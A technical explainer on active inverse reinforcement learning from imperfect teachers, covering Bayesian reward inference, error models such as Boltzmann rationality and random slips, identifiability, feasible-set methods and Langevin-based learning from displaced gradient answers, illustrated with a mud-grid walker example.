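# Active inverse reinforcement learning from an imperfect teacher

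## Inferring a reward from behaviour, by watching and by asking

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which is a rule that scores states and actions, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In the inverse problem, a system called the *learner* infers the reward from the behaviour or answers of a person or another system, called the *teacher*. In *active* inverse reinforcement learning, the learner also chooses what to observe, by asking the teacher for an action in a particular situation or an answer to a particular question.

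Inferring a reward from behaviour is useful in practice because people can often demonstrate a task they could not program, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give one of the main reasons to infer the reward rather than just copy the behaviour, which is that a small change in the environment can make copied behaviour useless, while the reward usually still applies. Their examples include taxi route prediction and helicopter aerobatics, where researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight.

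### Decision processes, policies and regret

The usual model of the teacher's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

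A walker moves on a grid, where the states are squares and the actions are steps to a neighbouring square. The goal lies two squares to the east, and the square in between is mud. The walker can step east into the mud (action 1) or north onto a dry path that leads round it (action 2); walls block the other directions. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the walk. Each of the three squares on the dry path gives a reward of −1. The muddy square gives a reward of −m, and the walker knows m but the learner does not. To keep the arithmetic short, γ is 1, so later rewards count in full.

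A *policy* is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *value* V^π(s) of a policy π is the total discounted reward it earns on average starting from state s. The *Q-value* Q\*(s, a) is the average total for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If mud costs 2, walking through it (action 1) has a Q-value of 10 − 2 = 8 and going round it (action 2) has 10 − 3 = 7. If mud costs 4, action 1 falls to 6 while action 2 stays at 7. *Regret* is the difference between the best policy's value and the value of the policy followed, V\*(s) − V^π(s). A walker who goes round the mud when it costs only 2 has a regret of 8 − 7 = 1.

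### One behaviour, many rewards

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of finding the reward that an agent is optimising, given a model of the environment and records of the agent's behaviour in various circumstances and of its sensory inputs. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, developed three algorithms for this problem and described the difficulty that has occupied the field since, which is that a large set of rewards makes any given policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no observed behaviour can rule it out.

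The walker example shows the milder but more troublesome form of this ambiguity. If a perfect walker steps into the mud, the learner can infer only that the mud's penalty, m, is at most 3, the total penalty of the dry path. Values of 1 and 2.5 fit equally well, but they predict different behaviour on a second map with two muddy squares in a row and a dry path of four squares. If m is 1, the straight route has a penalty of 2 and the walker should still take it. If m is 2.5, the penalty is 5 and the walker should go round. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) stresses that more than one reward can fit even when the learner knows the teacher's whole policy exactly. This happens for optimal teachers and for both of the common models of noisy ones, and the rewards that fit can lead to different behaviour in a new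 environment.

Some of the ambiguity survives any amount of data from a single environment. Choose any function Φ of the state and replace the reward R(s, a) by

R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Every Q-value at state s then rises by the same amount, Φ(s), so the gaps between actions stay as they were and the teacher behaves exactly as before. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves this for a standard noisy teacher. He also states the converse, which goes back to econometric work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002: under fixed dynamics, two rewards produce the same behaviour only if they differ by a term of this form. Behaviour shows which actions look better than others in the same state. It does not show how much of the advantage arrives at once and how much comes later.

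The scale of the reward causes a separate problem for learning from imperfect teachers. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that multiplying the whole reward by a constant can be indistinguishable from changing how noisy the choices are. A careless teacher with strong preferences can therefore look the same as a careful teacher with weak ones.

### Keeping every candidate, with a probability

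Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by a heuristic: among the rewards that fit, prefer one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the candidates instead and gave each a probability. The learner starts with a prior P(R), its probabilities over rewards before it has seen anything. A prior can carry knowledge about the task. For a planning problem, for instance, Ramachandran and Amir suggest one under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. The learner also needs a likelihood, the probability that the teacher would take action a in state s if the reward were R. Bayes' theorem then gives the *posterior*, the learner's probabilities after observing the pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₖ, aₖ):

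P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R).

Multiplying the likelihoods in this way assumes that the teacher is trying to collect reward rather than, say, exploring, and that the teacher's policy stays the same from one observation to the next.

For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir let the probability of an action grow exponentially with its Q-value. In the notation now common, which Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use, this is

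P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. A teacher who follows this formula is *Boltzmann-rational*, and β is the *rationality level*. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the teacher comes close to always picking the best action. Mistakes that cost little are common and expensive ones are rare.

Suppose the learner knows that the penalty for mud is either 2 or 4 and considers the two equally likely. Action 1 is better by 1 if the penalty is 2 and worse by 1 if it is 4. With β = 2, the teacher picks action 1 with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 if the penalty is 2 and 0.12 if it is 4.

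| | Mud costs 2 | Mud costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability that the teacher picks action 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Posterior after one choice of action 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Posterior after a second choice of action 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Each choice of action 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by e², about 7.4, and each choice of action 2 divides them by the same number. One choice of each returns the learner's probability for the first reward to 0.50. A single mistake by the teacher therefore cancels one correct answer and does no lasting harm, provided that β is right. One choice by a perfect teacher would have settled which reward is correct, while no number of choices would change the learner's belief if β were 0.

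Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann formula for a teacher who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the ways such a teacher might choose, the formula has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that margin. A wider margin gives a lower β. Economists derive nearly the same rule from models in which the agent always takes the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that with shocks from a particular distribution, the resulting choices match those of a teacher who is rewarded for some randomness. That teacher's Q-values allow for randomness in its later choices too, whereas Q\* in the formula above assumes optimal play afterwards. These derivations are good reasons to start from the formula, but they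 are not evidence that people err in this way, and other error models exist.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on teachers whose behaviour did not fit the formula. They generated random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect teachers, one that had learned by trial and error and stopped short of the optimal policy, and one that planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian learner came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies had lower loss. These results are encouraging, but Ng and Russell's algorithm was at a disadvantage because it was designed for optimal behaviour.

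### Watching and asking

A *passive* learner learns only from the behaviour it happens to observe. If the walker's daily route never passes any mud, the learner will still be at 0.50 after a year of watching. An *active* learner can put the walker in front of the mud on the first day. Bajgar and colleagues argue for active learning because demonstrations use up scarce human time, and because the risky situations in which a system most needs to behave well may hardly ever occur in ordinary data.

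The request that an active learner makes is a *query*, and researchers have studied several kinds:

- The learner picks a state and the teacher acts from there. Most earlier methods asked for a single action. Bajgar and colleagues ask for a whole trajectory, a run of states and actions, because a driver can more naturally drive for a while in a simulator than label a pile of unrelated snapshots.
- The learner picks the environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let it choose the dynamics under which the teacher performs the task, which attacks the ambiguity left by any single environment.
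- The learner shows two trajectories and asks which is better.
- The learner asks for a number, such as the reward of one state or the total for a trajectory. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, handle ratings and comparisons within one method.
- The learner offers a short list of candidate reward functions and the teacher picks the most suitable, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018).
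- The learner names a point, and the responding system returns the gradient of its own objective there, that is, the direction in which the objective rises fastest and how steeply.

Jeon and colleagues apply the Boltzmann formula to almost any kind of feedback by treating it as a choice from a set of options. Each option corresponds to some behaviour of the robot, and the formula uses the reward of that behaviour. A comparison has two options. If the learner shows the walker both routes and asks which is better, the totals are 8 and 7 when the penalty for mud is 2, and the probability of the right answer at β = 2 is again 0.88. The same approach covers unrequested feedback. A person who switches a robot off has chosen "stop here" over "carry on", and the robot can update its estimate of the reward from that choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*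 (2026) models demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in the same way.

### Knowing the reward or acting well

The questions a learner should ask depend on how the answers will be used. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted both to model how humans and animals learn and to build an agent that behaves successfully. Ramachandran and Amir turned these purposes into two tasks. *Reward learning* aims to estimate the reward itself accurately, which is what a biologist studying mice in a maze would want. *Apprenticeship learning* aims to find a policy that performs well under the true reward. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so for apprenticeship learning, the policy with the highest expected value under a posterior over rewards is the optimal policy for the posterior's average reward.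 The learner therefore doesn't need to plan for each candidate reward separately.

The same posterior serves both tasks, but the best next question can differ. On the walker's first map, a learner that only has to choose a route needs to know whether m is above or below 3. Once it is sure that the penalty for mud is below 3, more questions about the exact value would improve its estimate of the reward but leave its route unchanged. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a robot has four moves to collect food from a grid that holds four foods. Two routes might be best, and both collect the cherry and miss the pear. The robot therefore needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two queries, while a method that tried to learn every reward equally well would use four.

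*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes the leading method of choosing comparison queries as picking the one whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. It cites earlier work by Wilde and colleagues showing that this may be the wrong target if the learner has a goal other than learning those parameters. Recent experiments often test both kinds of score. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, pairs its posterior with a score for information about the reward and, separately, with a score for the risk of regret.

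The choice of goal also determines how to measure success. Arora and Doshi advise against comparing the values of the inferred and true rewards directly, because very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is not much better, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They recommend measuring the difference in value between the teacher's and learner's policies under the true reward, which is the regret if the teacher is optimal. Bajgar and colleagues also want a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the learner's policy is no more than a small ε. Villin and colleagues seek a reward whose optimal policy loses little value in *every* environment of a given set, which requires knowing more about the reward than learning for a single environment does.

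### Why errors matter more to a learner that asks

A passive learner uses its model of the teacher only to interpret behaviour that has already happened, while an active learner also uses it to predict answers and so decide which question to ask. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the learner computes how probable each answer to a candidate query is under its current posterior, and from that how much it can expect to learn. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also fixes, before each comparison, an assumption about which features of the two trajectories the person will pay attention to. If such a prediction is wrong, the learner can ask in the wrong places. Suppose the walker is tired at the muddy fork and the true β there is 0.2, while the learner assumes 2. The learner expects one choice to move its belief from 0.50 to 0.88 or 0.12, so it ranks the fork as an excellent place to ask, but an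 answer there justifies a move to only 0.55 or 0.45. A passive learner with the same wrong β would misread that answer just as badly, but it would not seek out more answers at the fork.

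## Mistakes in the teacher's choice of action

A teacher can understand a question and still answer it with the wrong action. A walker at a muddy fork may misjudge which route is better, or may choose the right route but slip and end up on the other. The learner may also record the wrong step because it is watching through fog, even if the walker made no mistake. A single wrong action looks the same in all three cases, but over many actions each kind of error produces a different pattern, and the learner's likelihood has to fit the pattern that the teacher's recorded actions follow.

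### Misjudged values and clumsy hands

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) catalogues misjudgements by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. The equation defines a state's value as the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Distorting the probabilities of the next states produces a teacher who overestimates their control over random events, or an optimist who expects good outcomes too often. Distorting the rewards produces a teacher who minds losses more than they value gains. Cutting the planning short produces a short-sighted teacher.

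A walker who looks only one step ahead compares the mud's penalty, m, with the penalty of 1 for the first dry square, and so goes round the mud whenever m is above 1. If m is 2, going round is a mistake that adds 1 to the total penalty. This walker will make it every time, so repeating the question won't average the error out.

In faulty execution, the teacher knows the best action but fails to carry it out, for example because their hand trembles or the remote control has awkward buttons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape, which people find hard to steer through a demonstration. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) argues that the rationality level β should therefore depend on the task and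 the interface, whereas earlier work mostly used a fixed default.

A learner that knows how often each slip happens can sum over the actions the teacher may have intended:

P(a performed | s, R) = Σ P(a performed | a′ intended) × P(a′ intended | s, R).

Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, simulated a drone with three actions that performs the intended one with probability 0.9 and slips into each of the others with probability 0.05. If the drone's intentions are always optimal, one performed action can shift the odds between two rewards by a factor of at most 0.9/0.05 = 18. A learner that can read the drone's commands does better, because the commands don't contain the slips, which are then part of the dynamics. A teacher who knows they have a tremor will also plan around it, for instance by keeping away from a ledge, so the Q-values should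 allow for slips too.

### When the learner sees the action badly

The standard definition of inverse reinforcement learning in Arora and Doshi's survey assumes that the learner observes every demonstration perfectly. Suppose a camera at the muddy fork records the walker's action correctly 80% of the time. A walker with β = 2 steps into the mud with probability 0.88 if the penalty for mud is 2 and 0.12 if it is 4. The camera therefore records a step into the mud with probability 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. One recorded step raises the learner's belief that the penalty is 2 from 0.50 to 0.73, whereas a perfect observation would raise it to 0.88.

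The learner can do better by also using the next observation. If the next image shows the walker on the dry path, the first report was probably wrong. Shahryari and Doshi used this reasoning in a method for a learner that hides from a patrolling robot and must infer the robot's routine, partly from its sound. They treat the robot's states and actions as hidden data. An observation model, P(o | s, a), gives the probability of each observation for each state and action. A single loudness reading indicates how far away the robot is but not which way it is moving, so they fit a curve to the loudness over each time step.

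For a sequence of observations ω, the probability of a possible trajectory T is

P(T | ω) ∝ P(ω | T) × P(T).

P(T) multiplies together the probabilities of the teacher's actions and of the resulting moves between states. The teacher's actions depend on the reward, however, which is what the learner is trying to find. Shahryari and Doshi get round this circularity with expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing the hidden data and refitting the model:

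1. Start from a random reward and compute the policy that follows from it.
2. Use that policy to weigh the trajectories that could have produced the observations, and compute how often, on average, the patroller moved forward or turned round. These are the two features in the reward.
3. Find the reward whose predicted behaviour matches those averages.
4. Compute the new policy and return to step 2, until the averages stop changing.

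There are usually too many trajectories to list, so the method samples them, redrawing one hidden state or action at a time.

The alternative picks the most likely state and action at each moment from the sound alone and treats the result as fact. It is faster than the hidden-data method, but fell behind it in simulation as the noise increased. In the physical trials, the learner had 30 minutes to observe a patrolling robot and then reach a goal without being seen. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with the hidden-data method, 4 of 10 with the alternative, and 1 of 10 when it moved at a random time. Ten runs are too few to be confident about the difference between 7 and 4, although the hidden-data method also did better in the noisier simulations.

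### Expensive mistakes and random slips

Even when the learner sees the action clearly, it needs a model of how likely each mistake is. Under the Boltzmann formula, a mistake becomes exponentially less likely as its Q-value falls further below that of the best action. If two actions' Q-values differ by Δ, the teacher picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)).

In the main alternative, the *random-slip model*, the teacher picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best action. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the teacher picks the worse one 5% of the time, no matter how much worse it is.

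Suppose the learner is choosing between two possible rewards. A different action is better under each, and the gap between the actions is 5 in both cases. On the walker's map, for example, the reward for mud might be −8, or +2 if the walker enjoys it. With β = 2, a teacher following the Boltzmann formula takes the better action with probability exp(10)/(1 + exp(10)) and the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(10)). One choice therefore shifts the odds between the two rewards by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000. Under the random-slip model, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, so the factor is 19.

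The two models can also be combined. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short video clips and assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time and otherwise follows the Boltzmann formula. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of error, even when one clip is much better. Every answer then has a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so one answer can shift the odds by a factor of at most 19. The table shows the probability of a mistake and, in brackets, the factor by which one choice shifts the odds between two opposite rewards.

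| Gap between the actions | Boltzmann, β = 2 | Random slips, ε = 0.1 | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% (2.7) | 5% (19) | 29% (2.4) |
| 1 | 12% (7.4) | 5% (19) | 16% (5.4) |
| 2 | 1.8% (55) | 5% (19) | 6.6% (14) |
| 5 | 0.005% (22,000) | 5% (19) | 5.0% (19) |

These differences matter most when the learner adds up evidence from several places. For example, the two rewards might also disagree at a second fork, where the gap is only 1. Under the Boltzmann formula, one mistake at the fork with the gap of 5 would then cancel five correct choices at the second fork, but under the random-slip model it would cancel only one. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that, after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

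The random-slip model has the opposite weakness, because it treats a choice between two nearly equal actions as strong evidence that the chosen one is better, although a sensible teacher could reasonably choose either. The combined model avoids both problems and looks like the safer default when nobody has measured how a teacher's errors vary with the gap in value between actions, but it requires a value for ε. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues do not explain their choice of 0.1, and fits ε to data instead.

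Simulated teachers often include both kinds of error. Those in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, follow the Boltzmann formula and then flip the answer with probability ε. A flip does more damage than a random answer, which is right half the time, so with a flip rate of 0.1, one answer can shift the odds by at most a factor of 9. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) draws β between 0.1 and 10 and ε between 0 and 0.2 for each simulated person. The resulting error rates are mostly between 15% and 40%, roughly in line with the 12% to 37% that an earlier study measured in people. Either model can produce an overall error rate of 20%, so telling them apart would require error rates at several known gaps.

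### Why some noise helps

A perfect walker steps into the mud whether it costs 1 or 2.5. With β = 2, a noisy walker steps in 98% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. The frequencies reveal how much better the action is, which the perfect walker's behaviour never could. For two actions, the Boltzmann formula gives

ln(p₁/p₂) = β × (Q₁ − Q₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two actions. If the walker steps in 73 times out of 100, β times the gap is about 1, give or take 0.2.

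Noise helps in this way only if mistakes become rarer as the gap between the actions grows. Under the random-slip model, the teacher picks the better action 95% of the time at every gap, so the learner learns no more from the frequencies than it would from a perfect teacher's choices. Too little noise doesn't help either, because at β = 2 and a gap of 5, the learner would wait for about 22,000 choices, on average, to see one mistake.

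Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the advantage in general terms. The full policy of a Boltzmann-rational teacher determines how all policies rank in that environment, whereas a perfect teacher's policy determines only which policies are optimal, except in a few special cases. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) had already worked out what each kind of policy determines about the reward, taking β as given. For a closely related noisy teacher, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends similar results to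 a wider class of noisy teachers. It notes that people do not follow the idealised model, and does not establish whether the wider class describes them better.

Chan and colleagues construct extreme cases, with one state, two actions and any number of possible rewards, in which a perfect teacher's policy gives no information about the reward but a Boltzmann-rational teacher's policy identifies it completely. This can happen if one action is always better, but by a different amount under each reward. The result assumes that the learner knows the teacher's exact action probabilities, which no finite number of answers can provide.

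They also ran experiments with limited data. They generated 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards, and simulated teachers with different kinds and degrees of irrationality. With trajectories of 30 steps, every kind of irrationality except a distorted view of gains and losses led, at some setting, to better inference than a perfect teacher did. Optimistic teachers led to the best inference, followed by teachers who misjudged how much control they had and teachers with Boltzmann noise at β = 10.

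A driving simulation shows that a misjudgement can help in the same way as noise. The learner had to identify which of four possible rewards a driver was following as it merged into traffic. When the driver planned 7 steps ahead, all four rewards led to much the same manoeuvre, so the learner gained almost nothing (0.004 units of information, where 1.39 would have identified the reward). When the driver planned only 3 steps ahead, the learner gained 0.70, about as much as narrowing four candidates to two. The short-sighted driver was more informative because it left the road to overtake when its reward favoured speed strongly enough.

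In all these comparisons, the learner knew exactly how the teacher was irrational and to what degree. Without that knowledge, the advantage can turn into a large loss.

### The rationality level and the scale of the reward

The frequencies of the teacher's choices determine the product of β and the gap, but not either one separately. A walker who steps into the mud 73% of the time might have β = 2 and a gap of 0.5, or β = 0.5 and a gap of 2. More answers at the same fork would only make the estimate of the product more precise. Moving to other environments does not help either if the whole reward is unknown, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the teacher's choice probabilities unchanged in every environment.

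Chan and colleagues showed the same effect in an experiment that varied the rewards and held β at 100. In a small grid with two sources of reward, the simulated person made fewer mistakes when both rewards were raised from 1 to 4, just as if β had risen.

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly in the environment where it learned, given enough data. The scale of the reward therefore doesn't matter if the only aim is to act well there. It does matter for guaranteeing that regret will stay below a stated amount, or when the learner has to weigh the inferred reward against a cost it already knows.

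The walker is an example of the second case. The learner knows that each dry square costs 1, so an error in β affects only its estimate of m. If β is 2, stepping in 73% of the time means a gap of 0.5, and m is 2.5. If β is 0.5, the gap is 2 and m is 1. These estimates give different routes on the second map, which has two muddy squares.

To separate β from the gap, the learner needs at least one choice for which it already knows the gap. It could ask the walker to choose between dry paths of three and four squares, where the gap is 1. A walker who takes the shorter path 88% of the time has a β of 2, and one who takes it 62% of the time has a β of 0.5. This assumes the walker is equally careful at both forks.

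Ghosal and colleagues use the same idea in a calibration phase, where they give the person a known reward to act on and choose the β that makes the person's responses most probable. In their simulations, four calibration rewards with five responses each were enough for the learner to do nearly as well as one that knew the true β. They describe the procedure as simple rather than practical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also concludes that β cannot be identified without a calibration reward.

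A learner can put a prior on both β and the reward and average over them, but the teacher's answers don't distinguish the two, so any separation comes from the prior. Many methods instead assume a value for β. Villin and colleagues, for example, treat the teacher's noise level as known in their main results.

### Learning without an optimal teacher

Another approach assumes only a limit on how much reward the teacher's mistakes lose, with no formula for the mistakes themselves. The learner then keeps the *feasible set*, which is every reward function compatible with the behaviour and the limit.

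*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines an optimal teacher with worse ones whose maximum loss the learner knows. In its two-state example, the optimal teacher takes action 1, which shows that the reward for action 1 is at least as high as the reward for action 2. A second teacher, who loses at most ξ, takes action 2, which shows that the two rewards differ by at most ξ. A mistake with a known maximum loss therefore gives information about the size of the gap, much as Boltzmann noise does, but only where the worse teacher acts differently from the optimal one.

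*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require an optimal teacher. It assumes that each teacher comes with a declared upper bound on its loss, and that no bound is so tight that it excludes a reward the learner is trying to recover. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every teacher's loss is within its bound. In a finite environment, these conditions are linear inequalities, so standard linear programming can search the remaining rewards.

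Suppose one walker always steps into the mud and loses at most 1 by doing so. Stepping in earns 10 − m and going round earns 7, so m is at most 4. A second walker always goes round and loses at most 0.5, so m is at least 2.5. The feasible set therefore runs from 2.5 to 4. The routes on the first map break even at m = 3, which is inside this range, so the learner can't tell which is better there. It can be sure that going round is best on the second map, where the routes break even at m = 2.

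Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set never grows as teachers are added, and that a new teacher shrinks it exactly when some remaining reward would make that teacher's loss exceed the declared bound. They also prove two limits on how badly the truly optimal policy can score under any reward left in the set. The first is small if some mixture of the teachers behaves almost optimally and their bounds are tight. The second is small if, for every seriously wrong reward, there is a teacher whose behaviour rules it out and whose declared bound is nearly exact, even if no teacher or mixture of teachers is close to optimal.

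A test of the method used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each teacher knew about one portal and ignored the rest. The policy that was optimal under the recovered reward fell short by 0.389 with one teacher and by 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy method, which fits a noisy-choice model to all the demonstrations together, the shortfall only fell from 0.564 to 0.550.

In a second test, five simulated teachers each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score responses from their examples. It scored the optimal response above a nearly optimal one 75% of the time with all five teachers. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing. Both tests suit the feasible-set approach, because the teachers' errors came from ignorance and recurred every time. Under a noisy-choice model, a teacher repeatedly walking past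 a portal is evidence that the portal is not worth using.

Because the approach makes weaker assumptions, it identifies the reward less precisely. The feasible set always includes constant rewards, and it grows as the bounds loosen, so the learner needs another rule to choose a reward from it. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the teachers most outperform a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be much worse. They acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and adding more teachers cannot restore it.

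The feasible set also does not assign probabilities to the possible answers to a new question, so an active learner cannot compute how much it should expect to learn from asking it.

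## Answers given at a different point from the one requested

A teacher can also give a correct answer to a slightly different question. Suppose a learner wants to find out how far from an obstacle a car should pass. It asks the driver to pass at 1 metre and report how much a little more room would improve the pass. The driver passes at 1.4 metres and correctly reports the improvement for that distance. This is a *displaced answer*, one that is correct for a point near the one requested. The error models for wrong actions don't apply to it, but a learner that records it under 1 metre will draw the wrong conclusion.

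Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, study teachers that are still learning and that answer at a different point from the one requested. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents the same algorithms with one more test.

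### Reading the reward from the teacher's steps

The teacher in this setting has N adjustable parameters, written together as θ, and R(θ) is the reward for each setting of them. The teacher has no formula for R. Each trial gives it a noisy estimate ∇r(θ) of the gradient, which is correct on average, and it takes a small step uphill:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η ∇rₖ(θₖ),

where η is the teacher's step size. A climber of this kind finds only the nearest peak, so after a while the teacher starts again from a random point, or another teacher takes over. The starting points follow a probability density q(θ).

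The learner sees the sequence of settings but does not know η. Successive settings differ by the gradient times η, so the learner can recover R only up to a constant factor, as when a teacher's rationality level is unknown.

Here R scores whole settings rather than single states and actions. If the teacher is solving a Markov decision process, θ describes its policy and R(θ) is the average reward per step that the policy earns. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the dynamics, which Ng and Russell's algorithms require. But it learns only how good each policy is in the teacher's environment, not how good that policy would be under other dynamics.

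### A random walk that maps the reward

A learner that only followed the gradients would end up on a peak and know little about the rest of the reward. Krishnamurthy and Yin instead use *Langevin dynamics*, a standard way of drawing samples from a probability distribution by adding random noise to each uphill step. If the learner is at the point α and receives gradients there, the rule is

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + μ (κ/2) ∇rₖ(αₖ) + √μ wₖ.

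Here μ is the learner's step size, wₖ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and κ = η/μ. The uphill part equals half the step the teacher would take from the same point, so the learner can apply the rule without knowing κ.

To see where the walk settles, imagine a large cloud of such walkers with density p(α). The gradient carries them uphill, a flow of p × (κ/2)∇R. The noise spreads them from crowded places to emptier ones, a flow of −½∇p. The cloud stops changing when the two flows cancel, which gives ∇ ln p = κ∇R, and therefore

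p(α) ∝ exp(κR(α)).

The learner records how often the walk visits each region and takes the logarithm, which gives κR plus a constant. If the walk spends 2.7 times as long near one setting as near another, the first setting's reward is higher by 1/κ. The reward estimate is least reliable where the reward is low, because the walk rarely goes there. With κ = 1, the walk visits a setting whose reward is 10 below the peak about once for every 22,000 visits to the peak.

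### Correcting for a displaced gradient

The active learner asks for the gradient at α. The teacher instead evaluates it at θ = α + v, where v is a random Gaussian displacement with standard deviation σ in each parameter. The teacher returns both the noisy gradient and θ.

Krishnamurthy and Yin give two practical reasons why a teacher might answer at a different point from the one requested. The first is inertia. A responding system may be unable to move to the requested point at once, so it answers from somewhere nearby. For example, a car that is 2 metres from the kerb cannot be 1 metre from it an instant later. The second is that when a robot learns from a person, it is hard to tell the person exactly which policy to perform. Both reasons are plausible, but Krishnamurthy and Yin do not measure displacements in any real system or person, so the Gaussian form is an assumption.

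The active learner's update is

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + μ K_Δ(θₖ − αₖ) × κ / (2 p(θₖ | αₖ)) × ∇rₖ(θₖ) + √μ wₖ.

It differs from the ordinary Langevin rule in two factors:

- K_Δ(θ − α) is a *kernel*, a symmetric weight that is large when θ lies within a distance of about Δ from α and close to zero further away. It integrates to 1. A Gaussian with standard deviation Δ is the usual example. The kernel makes the learner rely on answers from close by and almost ignore the rest.
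- p(θ | α) is the probability density of an answer landing at θ when the learner asks about α. Dividing by it stops the learner from giving extra influence to places where answers land often.

The learner adds the last term, √μ wₖ, as noise so that the walk explores. This noise is unrelated to the displacement v.

For Gaussian displacements, the density is

p(θ | α) = (2π)^(−N/2) σ^(−N) exp(−‖θ − α‖² / (2σ²)).

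Both the paper and the monograph print 2π to the power N, but the exponent should be N/2. A learner using the printed version would overstate every gradient by a factor of (2π)^(N/2), which is 6.3 with two parameters.

The learner's steps are small, so α hardly moves while many answers arrive, and what matters is their average effect. Averaging over the places where answers land gives

∫ [K_Δ(θ − α) / p(θ | α)] ∇R(θ) p(θ | α) dθ = ∫ K_Δ(θ − α) ∇R(θ) dθ.

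The density cancels, leaving an average of the gradient over a small neighbourhood of α, which approaches ∇R(α) as Δ shrinks. The learner then follows the ordinary Langevin rule, and the distribution of its samples settles on exp(κR) as before. Krishnamurthy and Yin outline this argument for the active algorithm and prove convergence in full for a passive one.

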